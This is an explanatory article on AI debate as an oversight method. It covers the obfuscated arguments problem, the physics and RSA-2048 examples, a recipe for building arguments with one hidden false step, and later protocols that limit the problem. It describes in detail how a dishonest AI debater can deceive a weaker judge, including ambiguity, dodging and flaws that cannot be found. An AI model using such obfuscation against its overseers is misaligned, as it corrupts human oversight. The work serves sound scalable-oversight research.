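# What AI debate still guarantees when dishonest arguments cannot be refuted

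## AI debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

AI debate is a method for training and questioning AI systems. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, a weaker judge (a person, or a model that imitates one) decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem with the common practice of training a model by having people rate its answers. This practice works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but when the model produces a proof that no rater can follow, raters begin to reward whatever looks right.

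A person who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge a dispute about it. In the basic game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debaters should be about equally able, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Using two copies of the same model meets this requirement. A debater is honest if it defends an answer it believes correct, and dishonest if it defends one it believes wrong. Irving and colleagues based the whole proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

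### How a short debate can settle a long argument

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, gives a toy example. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The rules require it to split the claim into smaller subclaims, so it says there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Since the total is too high, at least one of these counts must be too. The honest debater knows that there are only four primes up to 10 and challenges that subclaim. The dishonest debater has to split again, and says there are three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater challenges the second count, and the judge checks the five numbers and finds that only 7 is prime, so the count is false.

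If every claim branches into subclaims, the argument forms a tree whose leaves are subclaims small enough for the judge to decide directly. The judge in the prime debate followed one path to one leaf and did not check the others. Checking one leaf is sensible only because the honest debater chose the path. If the argument contained no lie, no path would lead to a false leaf, so a capable opponent's failure to reach one is evidence that the entire tree has no false leaves.

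Debate saves the judge more work as the tree grows. Counting the primes up to 2^100 by inspection means testing about 10^30 numbers. In a debate about the count, the debaters halve the range about a hundred times. The judge does a little addition at each step and tests one number at the end.

Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem of computational complexity, the field that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They modeled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single AI system gives it solutions to check, it can answer those in NP, where a "yes" is easy to verify once somebody has found the evidence. With two debaters, it can answer those in PSPACE, the class of questions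 that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. PSPACE includes the prime count and perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The proof rewrites any PSPACE question as a question about whether the first player can force a win in a game. Two debaters alternate statements for polynomially many turns, and then a quick check decides the winner. The first debater argues for yes and wins if the check comes out "yes". Whichever debater is arguing for the true answer can win against any opponent. A judge who can only run the final check therefore gets the right answer, provided that both sides play perfectly.

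The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to cover all of PSPACE. Their one experiment could not test the assumption. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a classifier that received only those pixels. The classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time from six random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9 percent of the games when the players chose the six. The players chose their moves by running 10,000 simulated continuations of the game with full access to the judge, and few real questions allow a search like that.

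### Soundness and completeness

A debate protocol, meaning its rules and rewards, needs two properties. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a hypothetical example in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value. The code's author traces through the function to defend it, the reviewer points to one call to a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge can check this without understanding the rest of the code.

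Soundness means that the judge does not accept false claims. If the change contains a bug, the judge should not accept the claim that it works. Completeness means that the judge accepts true claims the debaters can justify. If the code is correct and its author can defend each step, the judge should accept it whatever the reviewer alleges. A judge can easily achieve soundness alone by rejecting every claim, or completeness alone by accepting every claim. The 2018 theorem guarantees both for every question in PSPACE, as long as the debaters have unlimited computing power.

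### Obfuscated arguments in debates about physics

The OpenAI team first tested debate with people. Debaters who knew physics stood in for powerful AI systems, and people who knew little physics acted as judges. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

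Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. In free-form exchanges they dodged questions, so the team made each round turn on one chosen subclaim. Then they exploited ambiguity, using "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one branch of the argument and the ice plus its air bubble in another. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater puts a question to a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate, before the opponent could know which meaning would be convenient. (With human debaters the team had to approximate this.)

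One problem remained after these repairs. Elizabeth Barnes ran into it while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that the distances had to be equal, ignoring friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say which step was mistaken.

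In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that the trouble was general. As far as they could tell, they could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They named it an obfuscated argument: an argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both may know that one exists. They gave these conditions for it:

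- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that no simple way of searching it is likely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
- The honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw in the honest argument if it contained one.

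The last condition is easy to overlook, but the problem would be much milder without it. Honest arguments about hard questions are long too. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 subclaims with less than half of the tree filled in. A dishonest debater can claim that such a tree must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or not, the judge sees a long argument that one side calls trustworthy and the other calls flawed at some unknown point. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody has shown a flaw gives up soundness, while one who rejects every long argument that draws this complaint gives up completeness, because a debater can make the complaint without finding a flaw.

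Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play might be beyond real debaters. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation, in a way that was hard to tell from honest argument. Their evidence was informal. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had written a number of such arguments and found them convincing as examples when they looked them over, but had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

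### RSA-2048: a factor that both sides know exists

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a question from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number, the product of two large primes. Fast tests such as Miller–Rabin can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, but there is no publicly known way to factor a number of this size in a reasonable time. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that an 896-bit number was factored with Anthropic's model Claude in September 2026. Two months later, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA encryption with 2,048-bit keys, but *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) found no public evidence for the claim.

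Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater says yes, runs a primality test, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no and picks some number X. It makes two subclaims, that there is no factor below X and that there is no factor above X, with X placed so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. (It is enough to look for the smaller of the two primes, which must lie below the square root of RSA-2048. Within that range exactly one of the subclaims is false.)

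Both debaters have seen the result of the test, so both know that a factor exists. The honest debater must choose which subclaim to challenge, but it does not know which half of the range contains a factor. If it could reliably choose the right half, about a thousand such choices would narrow the range to a single number, and it would have factored RSA-2048. So it guesses, and the dishonest debater divides the chosen interval in the same way. After one wrong guess, the debate is in an interval that contains no factor. Everything the dishonest debater says from then on is true, and the judge at the leaf will confirm it.

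The honest debater can still argue from the primality test's result that the opposing argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can make the same claim about the proof behind the test.

Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would defeat a debate. The proof behind a primality test is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it should be far easier than factoring a huge number. An honest debater could probably convince a judge of this, and then the opponent's failure to name a mistake would be some evidence that the proof is correct. The last of their four conditions therefore fails here. They saw no comparable difference in the physics debates, where a judge who knows no physics could hardly tell which of two long arguments should be easier to check.

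### One false leaf in 1,024

Obfuscated arguments can also be manufactured to any size. Barnes and Christiano's recipe uses formal logic, where "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false. The dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. It picks some statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely true as false, and it offers two subclaims:

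- A
- A ⇒ F

The claims A and A ⇒ F together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, but neither debater knows which. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F; otherwise it is A.

Each subclaim then gets support of its own. For A, the dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement B and asserts both B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. For A ⇒ F it picks an uncertain C and asserts C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) along with (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). That makes four subclaims, and the false one depends on facts that nobody in the debate possesses:

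| A | The other statement | The one false subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

The debater can repeat this pattern for any number of levels. An implication with a true conclusion is always true, so a true subclaim gets two true supports, while a false subclaim gets one true support and one false one. Each further level therefore doubles the number of leaves, but still only one of them is false. After ten levels, 1,023 of the 1,024 leaves are true.

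An honest debater who has to guess at every fork reaches the false leaf in one of every 1,024 debates on average. Random checking by the judge hardly helps. If the judge initially considers a sound argument of this size, with no false leaves, and an obfuscated one with a single false leaf equally likely, checking one random leaf and finding it true raises the probability of a sound argument from 50 percent to about 50.02 percent. The judge would have to check 512 leaves for an even chance of finding the flaw, and adding ten more levels to the argument would raise that number to more than half a million.

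The recipe also has an informal version that avoids nested implications, which people don't use when they argue and which a judge could refuse to hear. Barnes and Christiano say this version is roughly how one builds the physics arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process to defend the subclaim. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever it wants.

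### What the limit on computing power costs

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope drawn from the 2018 theorem had been "overly optimistic". If the honest debater has limited computing power, one can trust essentially only the conclusions it has the resources to verify. For debaters that run in polynomial time, the class of questions shrinks from PSPACE to MA. Debate was attractive because nobody would have to write out the whole proof, but in MA one party must write out a complete proof of manageable length, which the judge checks with the help of some random choices.

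They had no fix. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call the assumption of unlimited debaters too strong, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems of debate. The original game therefore has no worst-case guarantee that honesty wins on every question when the debaters are systems that somebody could actually build. It still has some value, since debaters can find the flaws in arguments that are short or robust enough, and later protocols change the rules to remove the advantage of hiding a flaw. How much assurance can a debate still give when the dishonest side may have an argument that no participant can refute?

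## Arguments that debate can still check

An honest debater that does not know where a flaw lies can still look for it by choosing subclaims at random. Barnes and Christiano used this to test which arguments can still be trusted despite the obfuscated arguments problem. An argument passes if random choices would probably expose a flaw were its conclusion false. A small argument passes because it has few steps to check. A robust argument, whose conclusion is correct unless many of its steps are wrong, passes because a false conclusion would require many flaws, making it likely that a random choice would find one.

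### What random checks can find

Suppose the honest debater picks a branch at random at every fork until it reaches a leaf, which the judge then decides. In an evenly branching tree, this amounts to drawing one leaf at random. If a fraction f of the leaves are false, one draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability of finding at least one false leaf is therefore

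1 − (1 − f)^k

For a 95 percent chance, k has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is roughly 3/f when f is small.

| Share of leaves that are false | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |
| 1 in 1,024 | about 3,070 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |

An obfuscated argument with one false leaf among 1,024 needs about 3,070 checks, three times the number of leaves, because independent draws keep returning to leaves the judge has already seen. A judge who never rechecked a leaf would still have to check 973, nearly all of them. An argument that can be wrong only if at least a tenth of its leaves are false needs 29 checks, whether it has a thousand leaves or a billion.

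The shape of the tree also matters. Suppose a tree has ten forks, each leading to one leaf and the next fork, except the last, which leads to two leaves. The tree has only eleven leaves, but a random descent reaches each of the two deepest ones only once in 1,024 tries on average. A small argument is safe only if somebody reads all of it or spreads the checks evenly over its leaves.

### Robust arguments

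A robust argument may contain some mistakes and still have a true conclusion. If 5 percent of its leaves are wrong, 29 checks have a 77 percent chance of finding at least one false leaf. A judge who rejects the argument at the first false leaf will therefore often reject a true claim. The debater defending the argument can avoid this by conceding the weak points in advance.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a protocol. In one example, the claim is that most of the published literature supports some statistical assumption. One debater, the proposer, says which papers support the assumption. The other, the challenger, picks one of those papers for closer debate.

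Suppose the proposer claims that most of 99 papers support the assumption, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are wrong. The challenger does not need to know which ones, because about a quarter of the entries are wrong and checking 11 at random finds an error with 95 percent probability. If the proposer had listed only 50 papers, a single wrong entry would overturn the majority, and the challenger would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets the challenger win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in single subclaims.

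Li and colleagues measure this delicacy by a number ρ, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, and every set of answers whose reversal would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. The challenger uses weights that achieve this minimum and picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to them. If the proposer's conclusion is false, its wrong answers form one of these sets. They therefore have a total weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

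For the list of 66 papers, ρ is about 4, and for the list of 50 it is 50. If an argument needs all of its q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q. Over d rounds of debate, the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, so 191 runs give a 95 percent chance of exposing the lie at least once. With 99 subclaims in each of the three rounds, the full tree has 970,299 leaves. In the obfuscated argument built from implications, both subclaims must hold at each of ten forks, so ρ is 2 and the chance is again one in 1,024.

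This guarantee holds for every question and against any dishonest strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an equivalent condition, which they call stability, in their prover-estimator protocol. Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what people think is to ask them. When every step has sensitivity at least ρ and no two leaves contain the same question, a protocol needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d human answers, including those the challenger looks up for itself, to be right 95 percent of the time.

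Robust arguments may not need a debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) studied computations that rely on human answers to questions of judgement and give the same result even if a fraction ε of those answers are wrong. They proved that a judge can verify such a computation with about 1/ε questions and only one AI system, assuming the system cannot break the cryptography involved. They see using only one system as an advantage, since debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which has a reason to be truthful.

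Not every argument has such a shortcut. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that short proofs of this kind are impossible for computations that consult a random oracle, an idealized box of random answers. Chen and colleagues explain that the judge would have to check every answer if the result depends on all of them being right. An opponent is most useful for these fragile arguments because it can search them and tell the judge where to look.

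### Writing the whole argument out

Barnes and Christiano's limit for debaters with realistic computing power is the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is not trusted, writes out the complete proof, and Arthur checks it. If the claim is true, some proof must convince Arthur more than two thirds of the time, and if it is false, every proof must convince him less than one third of the time.

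A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that each debater write up a detailed argument in advance and that the opponent quote the passages it disputes. The reply was that this is close to how one would run debate in practice, but that it works only when the argument is short enough to write down.

Debate can save most of the human work of checking an argument even when every step is written out. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with the computing power to write and check every step could skip the debate and use a model that imitates a human checker to check both arguments. But a model of human judgement can be wrong, and asking people about every step is expensive.

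### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how much it can save. The protocol is doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only modest resources. It starts from a list of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Some steps are mechanical, while others require human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The model treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The debaters predict the answers, and only the judge asks real people. The debate then goes as follows:

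1. The proposer carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including its prediction of every human answer.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking at most one human question. If the step is right, the proposer wins; if not, the challenger wins.

If the proposer's answer is correct, the proposer can write the true record, and no challenge will succeed. If the answer is wrong, the record must contain a step that does not follow from the entries before it, since a record with no such step would end in the right answer. An honest challenger carries out the instructions itself, compares the two records and names the first entry that differs. All earlier entries are correct, so the judge will find that this one is wrong.

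If a task takes time T, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is hardly more than doing the task once. The judge's time grows only with the length of a single question and the logarithm of T. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so soundness and completeness both hold on every question.

An obfuscated argument needs subclaims that neither debater can settle. No such subclaims can occur here, because both debaters can carry out every step. For example, to claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in some range, a proposer would have to write out the divisions. Splitting a claim into halves is also safe when both debaters can carry out every step. In another version of the protocol, the proposer states only the computation's state at the halfway point, the challenger says which half is wrong, and they continue with that half.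 The challenger never has to guess, because it can run either half. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

The instructions can also describe how to check a solution. The proposer writes a solution and a full argument for it, and the debaters dispute whether the argument passes the check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A judge who read only a few randomly chosen sentences would probably miss the comma. In the debate, the challenger reads the whole contract, and the human judge looks only at the disputed sentence.

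### When people disagree about a step

Two people asked the same question may give different answers, so a second protocol treats human answers as probabilistic. Suppose the proposer, an AI system, reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out one study as clearly flawed. It must also state how likely a person is to agree that the study is clearly flawed, say 75 percent. If the challenger objects, the judge asks a number of people, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

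This version depends on a number K. If the probability of each human "yes" shifts by at most δ, the probability that the whole procedure ends in "yes" must shift by less than Kδ. The number of the judge's questions grows in proportion to K², so the protocol saves human work only if K is well below the square root of T. An argument that needs every one of T uncertain judgements to come out "yes" can have a K close to T, in which case the protocol saves no human work. The contract suits debate only if people would give a firm answer about the disputed sentence.

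In the noisy version, an honest proposer with a true claim wins at least 60 percent of the time, and a dishonest one with a false claim wins at most 40 percent. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. The number of questions humans must answer stays constant as the task grows, but it is large. Taken literally, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers when K is 1. A version of this theorem with different constants has also been checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

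### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses how many bits of the input and the debate a judge must read. It describes a computation as a circuit of two-input logic gates. The proposer writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge then reads that gate's number, its claimed value and its two inputs, which take at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates.

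A circuit with a million gates requires 23 bits by this formula, and one with a trillion requires 43. The judge cannot read many fewer, because if the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits, which is 20 for a million-bit input. Choosing at random what to read saves at most a few bits.

Most of these bits are an address, so their number is a poor measure of how much human judgement the debate takes. In the circuit debate, the judge makes one decision, about one gate. The result also assumes all-powerful debaters. For a circuit of manageable size, an honest debater hardly needs that power, since it only has to evaluate the gates. But the paper's main theorem extends the logarithmic bound to essentially all of PSPACE, where the honest side may have to play a game perfectly. It is an open question whether the bound holds for debaters with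 limited computing power.

When a debate comes down to one human decision and that decision is wrong, the wrong debater wins. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Asking more people averages out random disagreement, but not a mistake that nearly everybody makes. The judge may also have to be very accurate. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up for the physics debates, the debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

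### What the checkable classes leave out

Doubly-efficient debate can no longer be used to explore an argument that nobody has written out. In the earlier example of the large program change, the programmer would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The full explanation can be much longer than the work it explains. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) considers AI systems that have learned shortcuts no person can check directly. If a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full record has a million steps. If the challenger could choose one step and have only that one explained, the debaters would write only 2,000 steps. But the proposer may then make an obfuscated argument by filling its short record with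 answers that neither debater can verify, one of which is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a fix in which the challenger gives the proposer a similar problem and hides the answer. A proposer that cannot solve it probably could not have known the answers in its record either. This requires the challenger to make up such problems together with their answers, which for some cryptographic puzzles is as hard as solving them. They also did not know how to define when two problems are similar enough that failing to solve one is evidence that the proposer could not solve the other.

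Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to check. They gave reasons but did not estimate how many such decisions there are. An expert can be rightly 90 percent confident in far more answers than they could justify step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. The confidence may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems, and a person or model that learned this way may have no chain of reasons to give.

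Li and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that we should distrust any argument that rests on many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. If they are right, some of the excluded arguments never deserved much confidence. Chen and colleagues add that rephrasing questions or asking several people can often make a task more robust.

These remedies work well for a question such as what most studies have found, but some questions are inherently fragile. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power without the legislators who passed them noticing. The claim that a bill contains no such phrase is true only if every phrase is harmless. Asking five lawyers about each phrase makes the individual answers more reliable, but a single harmful phrase still makes the claim false.

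Still, a bill has a limited number of phrases, and an AI system could write an explanation of each. Doubly-efficient debate can check these explanations, provided people can judge the disputed one. So debate can still check a fragile argument if it can be written out in full. It can also check a robust argument of any length, because random checks are enough. It mainly can't check decisions that one mistake can overturn and whose reasoning nobody can fully write out. Expert judgement built on long experience is often like this, and much of what a model has learned from its training data may be too.

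## Whether an obfuscated debate misleads the judge or only leaves the question open

After a debate over an argument that nobody can refute, the judge may have learned nothing, may lean toward the false answer, or may lean toward the true one with less confidence than a better debate would have given. A judge who knows that the question is still open can look for other evidence or put off acting, which a confidently wrong judge sees no need to do.

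### The likelihood ratio of a transcript

Bayes' rule separates the three outcomes. The judge starts with some odds that the claim is true and, after reading the transcript, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

P(transcript | claim true) / P(transcript | claim false)

The numerator is the probability of this transcript if the claim is true, and the denominator is its probability if the claim is false. A judge who starts at even odds and reads a transcript that is four times as likely if the claim is true ends at odds of four to one, or an 80 percent probability that the claim is true. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models the judge of a debate this way, using the logarithm of the ratio for the debaters' initial answers and later messages together.

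Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument.

- The judge learns nothing if the ratio is 1, because the same transcript was equally likely either way.
- The judge moves toward the falsehood if they take the ratio to be above 1.
- The judge moves toward the truth by too little if the ratio is below 1 but closer to 1 than in a fair debate, meaning one in which the honest side could find the flaw and show it.

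The judge has to estimate the correct ratio, which depends on how often true and false claims lead to such a transcript. A judge who estimates it correctly, and whose starting odds were right, will still get some debates wrong, but 80 percent of the claims they rate as 80 percent likely will be true. Only a wrong estimate can mislead the judge systematically.

### Why honest and obfuscated arguments look alike

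An opponent with no better reply will complain of a hidden flaw whether or not there is one, so the complaint has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Checking a few steps adds little evidence because, as Barnes and Christiano observe, every step the judge checks in an honest argument turns out correct, and so does almost every step in an obfuscated one. In the earlier example, where the flawed argument has one false leaf among 1,024, checking ten different leaves and finding them all true raises the judge's confidence that the argument is sound only from 50 percent to 50.2 percent.

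Li and colleagues proved a lower bound that implies choosing the leaves more cleverly would not help much. Any judge who asks people ten questions about this argument would accept some flawed version of it almost as often as the sound one, with a difference of less than one percentage point. This holds even if the judge can read the entire argument and has an honest opponent's help.

In the honest physics arguments of 2020, the debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf was about 100 percent versus 96 percent, and the judge often had to be 99 percent sure. The scoring rule helps explain the 99 percent. Barnes and Christiano scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be the case. Rewarding whichever debater came closer to the truth would not have worked, because if the honest probability of a claim is 98 percent and the dishonest debater says 99.99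 percent, the dishonest debater comes closer 98 percent of the time.

The honest debater's "about 100" percent could be 99.9 percent. The honest debater then beats an opponent who said 96 percent by ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04, if the leaf is true, and loses by ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7, if it is false. On average, the honest debater scores higher only if the judge is at least 98.9 percent sure that the leaf is true. If the honest debater says 99.99 percent, the judge has to be at least 99.3 percent sure.

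These small differences add up over a whole tree. If an argument needs all 30 of its leaves to be true, and the leaves are independent, it has a 97 percent chance of holding when each leaf is 99.9 percent likely, but only a 29 percent chance when each is 96 percent likely. A dishonest opponent can therefore cast serious doubt on a sound argument without disputing any leaf by more than four percentage points, and a judge who knows no physics can hardly tell which figure is right.

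With an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater is the one who vouches for every leaf. The honest debater can say only that each leaf is slightly doubtful, with about a 99.9 percent chance of being true if one in 1,024 leaves is false. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post noticed that the honest expert in an argument about a ball on a string had spread doubt evenly over the subclaims, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The judge sees one debater who is certain and another who is slightly less certain, and either could be the honest one.

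Barnes and Christiano considered whether there might be another way to detect obfuscated arguments. Such an argument is rarely why anyone believes its conclusion. But an honest debater may also have reached the answer through intuition or a shortcut, and must then construct a different argument that the judge can follow.

### When nobody finds a flaw

Textbooks of informal logic call it a fallacy to conclude that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that some versions of this reasoning are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) presented experimental evidence for the Bayesian account. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it was there. If a thorough search of a room turns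 up no keys, they are probably elsewhere. But Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope, so failing to see it is no evidence either way.

Debate relies on this kind of inference when the judge treats an opponent's silence as evidence. Let f be the probability that the opponent would have found a flaw, and shown it to the judge, if the argument had one. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the argument is sound, and that nobody can show a flaw in a sound argument. The outcome "no flaw found" then has probability 1 if the argument is sound and 1 − f if it is flawed. The likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − f), and the probability that the argument is sound becomes

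1 / (1 + (1 − f)) = 1/(2 − f)

| Chance f that the opponent would have found a flaw | Probability that an unrefuted argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.03 percent |
| 0.5 | 67 percent |
| 0.9 | 91 percent |
| 0.99 | 99 percent |

(A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the claim may be somewhat more likely than the argument.)

A judge who believes that f is 0.9 is therefore 91 percent confident that an unrefuted argument is sound. Suppose there are 2,000 arguments, half of them sound. If f is 0.9, opponents expose 900 of the 1,000 flawed arguments. That leaves 1,100 unrefuted arguments, of which 1,000 are sound, so 91 percent is correct. Now suppose the flawed arguments are all obfuscated and f is actually 0.001. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* equates the opponent's search with random guessing, which succeeds about once in a thousand tries in a tree with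 one false leaf among 1,024. Opponents then expose only one flawed argument, leaving 999 alongside the 1,000 sound ones. The judge should be about 50 percent confident, but is still 91 percent confident because they believe f is 0.9.

Obfuscation therefore leaves a judge who knows how hard the flaws are to find with less information, and it misleads a judge who overestimates how likely a search is to find them. Even the better-informed judge should have only 50 percent confidence in the example's 1,000 sound arguments, because the flawed ones look the same, whereas a fair debate would have justified more.

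Usually both debaters offer an argument, and each says that the other's is flawed. Suppose exactly one of two arguments, A and B, is sound, the judge starts at even odds, and nobody finds a flaw in either. If f_A and f_B are the chances that someone would have found a flaw in each, the probability that A is the sound one is

(1 − f_B) / ((1 − f_A) + (1 − f_B))

In the RSA-2048 example, A is the proof behind the primality test and B is the claim that no interval contains a factor. If a mistake in the proof would be found 90 percent of the time and a factor only 0.1 percent of the time, the judge should be 91 percent confident in A. This is why Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater could win that debate. The physics judges could not tell which of two arguments was easier to check, so they should have stayed near 50 percent. A judge who swapped the two chances would be 91 percent confident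 in the wrong side.

Even in ordinary debates, people can easily read too much into the lack of a refutation. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In 46 percent of the judges' mistakes, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33 percent, the judge had stopped too early, after a single round or right after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning.

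Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in these debates. Their debaters could quote the story, and the judge could ask questions. Both features probably keep f fairly high, since the opponent can find a passage that contradicts a false claim. The result provides little evidence about questions that no short quotation can settle.

### A judge who does not know how good the search was

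Few judges could say whether f is 0.9 or 0.001. A judge who finds both values equally likely can use their average, about 0.45, and arrive at 65 percent. But this average has to describe the arguments that dishonest debaters make, and they prefer arguments whose flaws are hard to find. A judge who overlooks this preference makes a mistake similar to one described in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), where the judge treats the arguments as if they had arisen independently and ignores that debaters may select evidence strategically.

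Training can make a judge's estimate of f outdated. Suppose opponents find 99 percent of ordinary flaws and 0.1 percent of obfuscated ones. If a tenth of the flawed arguments are obfuscated, f is 0.89, and a judge who has learned this from experience is right to give an unrefuted argument a 90 percent chance of being correct. If dishonest debaters then learn to obfuscate nine tenths of their flawed arguments, f drops to 0.10 and that chance drops to 53 percent. The judge may notice only that opponents find fewer flaws, which would also happen if the debaters had become more honest.

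Feedback helps judges when somebody knows the correct answers. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate so that the judges could adjust, but they note that such feedback may not be available when AI systems debate each other. They expect judges to learn how skilled the debaters are, and hope that a debater's failure to refute a claim can then count as proof of it. Until then, judges can require positive proof of an answer before deciding for it, though this gives up some of debate's power.

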